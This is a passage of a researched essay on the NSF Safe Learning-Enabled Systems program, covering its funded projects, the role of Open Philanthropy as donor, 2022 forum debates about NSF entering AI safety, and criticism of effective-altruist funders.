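These precedents are imperfect comparisons for SLES because the NFL, the alcohol companies and Amazon all stood to lose money if the research produced unfavorable findings. The usual safeguards are designed for that situation: they keep donors from choosing the researchers and protect the freedom to publish. Open Philanthropy had no AI product that an SLES project could discredit, so there was less reason to fear that it would want a study suppressed.

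A donor with a cause mostly wants researchers to work on its problem, and it can achieve this by choosing the topic, which merit review does not control. It may also care about the results. Strong evidence that AI systems are easy to make safe would weaken the case for many of Open Philanthropy's other grants. This interest is harder to disclose than a commercial one because convictions, unlike sales, do not appear in an organization's accounts.

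The Gates Foundation had a cause as well, but its part in BREAD seems to have been much less controversial than Amazon's part in the fairness program. One likely reason is that hardly anyone doubts that crop disease and drought harm poor farmers. Researchers disagreed far more in 2023 about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a donor that helped put the subject on a federal agency's agenda had more effect on an unresolved scientific dispute. That does not make the gift improper, because an agency that waits for consensus will fund little work on new risks, and the research may settle the dispute.

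The Alignment Project has both charitable and corporate donors. Some of the charitable funders exist to reduce risks from AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell systems whose controllability the grantees may investigate. OpenAI argues that independent teams can test assumptions and pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. This is a good reason to fund outside research, and it is also a reason to keep the companies from scoring the applications.

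## What the money funded and how observers judged the arrangement

In October 2023, NSF announced the first SLES awards, totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects at 15 institutions. This was slightly more projects than NSF had planned for a round. The table groups the projects by subject, using the short summaries NSF published with the announcement.

| Subject | Institutions | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
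| Robots, vehicles, power systems, reinforcement learning | Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when needed |
| | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems that stay safe in rare events |
| | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safe "distributional" reinforcement learning |
| | Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with mathematical and empirical guarantees |
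| | Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Trade-offs between safety and learning in unknown environments |
| | Virginia | Stress tests of self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios |
| | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems |
| Generative AI | Harvard | Theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT keep to their intended behavior |
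| | UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing safety constraints on what a model generates |
| Unfamiliar data | Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting inputs unlike those a system normally handles |

The groups overlap somewhat. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error, helps train chatbots as well as robots, and a method for detecting unfamiliar data could be useful almost anywhere. But most of the teams had a physical system in mind.

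Several of the funded teams planned to let a learned component act while surrounding it with checks that engineers can analyze. Examples include the Princeton supervisor and the Illinois team's "Data-enabled Simplex". A Simplex design pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that takes over when the machine nears the limits of safe operation. The Michigan team worked on the learning itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which can hide rare disasters, so the team used distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole spread of outcomes and lets a designer limit the worst ones.

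Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* proposed a new formal language for stating what a system must do over time when its learned parts are uncertain. The researchers then planned to develop tools to determine whether the system meets the requirement and to measure numerically how safe it is, and to try them on small self-driving cars. The approach is very close to what NSF had asked for in the safety plan.

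The Harvard project comes closest to addressing the concern that AI might competently pursue the wrong objective, and it is the only one whose title mentions the long term. NSF's summary of the UCLA project also mentions aligning AI with human values, along with preventing bias and building public trust.

### The second round and the fate of the awards

NSF does not appear to have published a similar list for the second round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine software with physical machinery, lists two awards that run from October 2024 to September 2027. One pays Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University to test, debug and repair self-driving software for near-collisions. The other funds Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech to combine learning methods that rely on an explicit model with methods that do not. A third award, worth $1,499,417, appears in the University of New Hampshire's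 *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. That is just under NSF's limit of $1.5 million per project.

All three continue the first round's emphasis on physical systems, but two of them come from a website about such systems, so they are not a fair sample. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), on Rajeev Alur's workshop, is better evidence. It covers people from both rounds and states that most SLES investigators "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods". Cyber-physical systems are machines under software control, and formal methods are techniques for proving that a system meets a specification. The grantees presented their work in talks and posters, but the report focuses on what researchers should do next and does not give individual projects' results.

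Not all of the award abstracts credit the donors. The Augusta abstract mentions a partnership with Open Philanthropy, but the Georgia Tech abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, does not. NSF may have used up the gift in the first round, or someone may have left the sentence out.

It is unclear whether the recent disruption at NSF has affected SLES. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks terminated federal grants, reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley in April 2026, alleging that researchers had not adequately disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Berkeley is a partner in two first-round SLES projects, but neither is known to be among the 18. At least one SLES project seems to have continued normally. GrantEngine lists an award with the same abstract as the Nebraska and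 Augusta project, but its award number suggests fiscal 2026. The new number may reflect a researcher's move to another university.

### What forum members predicted in 2022

A year before SLES opened, people in the effective altruism movement argued about whether they wanted NSF involved in AI safety research. The debate arose when NSF asked the public to suggest 2023 topics for a different program, the Convergence Accelerator. *Action*, a January 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recruited readers to send coordinated responses in favor of AI safety. It quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who said a similar effort had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021. That decision brought $9 million in federal funding, including money for her own research.

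Supporters wanted NSF involved mainly because they expected it to raise the field's prestige and draw in researchers who would otherwise never have worked on AI safety. They also hoped for millions of dollars in new grants. Dori-Hacohen thought that even a failed campaign might persuade NSF's program managers to take the subject seriously.

One commenter replied that private funders already had more money for AI safety than good applicants to spend it on. Because NSF took over six months to evaluate a proposal, the commenter thought the best safety researchers would probably apply elsewhere. That would leave NSF with academics from neighboring fields, who could reframe their existing research as "safety" and dilute the field. A supporter accepted that some money would be wasted but thought the chance of more good research was worth it.

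Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a related forum, went further and called NSF's involvement "likely net-negative for the world". He said everyone he had talked to in the movement who had taken government money seemed to regret it, because it had distorted their research. He thought agencies like NSF had derailed other fields, such as nanotechnology, by changing researchers' incentives. He also worried, though with less certainty, that prestigious research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could encourage countries or companies to race to build it.

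The debate was about another program, but the SLES awards offer evidence on some of these predictions. The critic was roughly right about speed. NSF announced the first winners about five months after the deadline, and the three known second-round projects started seven to nine months after the deadline for that round.

The evidence on relabeling is mixed. The Georgia Tech abstract cites the growing size and new capabilities of learning-enabled systems, and the need for robustness to extreme events and monitoring for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". Nearly all of this comes from NSF's description of the program. The proposed tools come from control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, and control theory was already one of Vamvoudakis's specialties. This looks like what the critic predicted. But applicants often borrow a funder's language, and Vamvoudakis also specialized in safe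 autonomy, so he had little need to relabel his work. Control engineers were proving that machines stay within safe limits long before effective altruists took an interest in AI. SLES seems to have paid for real safety research, though often not the kind of "safety" its critics on the forum had in mind. A proper test would compare the winning proposals with the same researchers' earlier work, but NSF publishes only abstracts.

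Supporters were right that NSF money would reach new people, since most grantees came from outside machine learning. It is harder to tell whether any of them became interested in advanced AI. The 2025 workshop is a modest sign that the communities were mixing. Alur also invited specialists in language models and learning theory, and the workshop report cites a paper on guaranteed-safe AI co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent scientists who have warned of catastrophe from AI. The report also cites a test Hendrycks co-wrote for attacks on language models, a subject SLES had excluded.

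Naira Hovakimyan, who leads the Illinois project on adaptive systems, called her award "very prestigious" in an article by Tucker for the university. Her comment shows that an NSF grant is good for a professor's standing, but not that concern about AI catastrophe became more respectable, because her subject, the control of autonomous machines, was already respectable.

Eleven awards and a few more from the next round are not enough to show whether NSF's entry was good or bad for the world. They make Habryka's concern about a race less pressing, because research on power grids and small cars is unlikely to make anyone hurry to build AGI. For the same reason, that research may do little for people who wanted NSF to study the dangers of AGI. One supporter had suggested limiting NSF's grants to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, because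 most alignment researchers agreed on its value, but none of the 11 first-round summaries mentions interpretability of this kind.

### Whether the research matters for advanced AI

The reaction to Hendrycks's announcement of SLES was mostly enthusiastic. One reader pointed out that $20 million was roughly what the world had spent on AI safety in 2020, which was estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The comparison overstates the program's relative size, because NSF planned to spend the money over two years and private funding had grown since 2020. A Potomac Officers Club report on the views of Michael Littman, the NSF division director, quoted praise for "some really fantastic proposals," though Littman's position meant he was not a neutral judge.

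After NSF named the winners, two people on an online forum disagreed about how much of the research was relevant to AGI. One, who had compiled a survey of AI safety research, thought only Sharon Li, who led the Wisconsin project, was doing relevant work. The other had read the abstracts and thought most of the projects were potentially relevant. This person also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff helped evaluate the proposals and would not have chosen many irrelevant ones.

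That last argument is mistaken, because NSF's solicitation allowed the donors to observe the review but not take part in it. The list of winners is therefore evidence of what NSF and its reviewers valued, and does not show that Open Philanthropy considered any particular project relevant.

The first view seems too strict. If a method for spotting unfamiliar data counts, Harvard's work on keeping generative AI to its intended behavior seems to count too. The second view is probably too generous, for reasons given in the workshop report. Formal verification has "serious scalability challenges" and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as formulas. Strong mathematical bounds are difficult to achieve for large language models in practice. A proof that a small car avoids obstacles will therefore not extend to a chatbot, though some of the general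 ideas could, such as a supervisor that can override a more capable system.

The donors and the grantees also seem to have understood the program differently. Open Philanthropy filed its gift under risks from advanced AI, while the workshop report traces the program to robotics and control. The report describes safety for chatbot users as no less important but "less well-defined", which it gives as the reason for bringing in other researchers. Workshop participants listed "avoiding catastrophic failures" as one meaning of safety, but the largest harm in their examples comes from a fleet of self-driving cars all making the same bad decision.

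At the first round's average of about $1 million per project, the two generative AI projects would have cost about $2 million, less than half of the donors' gift. If the donors mainly wanted research on advanced AI, they could have funded more of it through direct grants. The gift makes more sense if they also valued NSF's prestige, the new researchers or the engineering methods for their own sake.

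### The concern about effective altruist funders

People in the movement feared that NSF would dilute their cause, while outside critics have feared that funders linked to effective altruism would steer public research toward their own priorities. The main public dispute over such funders' influence involved the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

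In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to study how to test the safety of AI models. On December 14, House Science Committee leaders from both parties wrote to the agency about research grants it planned in connection with the new US AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not been transparent or announced a competitive process, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They also questioned the quality of AI safety research by outside groups, which they said routinely "hide behind secrecy".

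Press coverage identified RAND, a large policy think tank, as NIST's planned partner and described it as "tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry" and the "controversial" effective altruism movement. The letter mentioned neither RAND nor effective altruism. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) added that RAND had helped shape Biden's order. If so, an organization with these ties had advised the government on a policy and then stood to receive money under it. That is a fair reason for concern, but the lawmakers' recorded complaints were about procedure and scientific quality, and would apply to any partner, whatever its philosophy.

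Other critics object to the philosophy itself. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, collects criticism of a group of movements that includes effective altruism. DAIR is the research institute of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on the harms of current AI. The page links to an essay by Émile Torres on the "disturbing secular religion" of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It also quotes a news article on how a cryptocurrency tycoon's gift "starkly illuminates the rising financial power of AI-focused organizations".

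None of this criticism is about SLES, and nobody appears to have published a similar criticism of it. The general argument could still apply, because a donor with firm views on AI helped pay for a federal program on the subject.

NSF chose the SLES winners through an open call and merit review, which is a good answer to the complaint about competition. The awards are further evidence that the donors did not steer the selection, since a funder worried about advanced AI would be unlikely to spend most of its money on robots, vehicles and power systems. The donors also seem to have taken little part afterward. The 2025 workshop's participant list includes six people from NSF and nobody from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

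AI safety was already on the government's agenda before the donors offered money. A commenter in the 2022 debate pointed out that the federal plan for AI research, updated in 2019, included a strategy for the safety and security of AI systems. It covered badly specified goals, transparency and even long-term safety and value alignment. This makes it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy introduced the idea to government. But the plan didn't allocate money, and the commenter was unsure whether it would lead to anything useful. The donors could still have moved safety ahead of other priorities in the same plan.

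The clearest documented attempt to influence NSF's priorities is the 2022 campaign for the Convergence Accelerator. It was open and legitimate, since NSF had asked for suggestions and disinformation researchers had apparently done the same thing successfully. But Dori-Hacohen wanted several people to send "distinct but related proposals", and program managers who did not know the responses were coordinated could have overestimated how many researchers had reached the same view independently.
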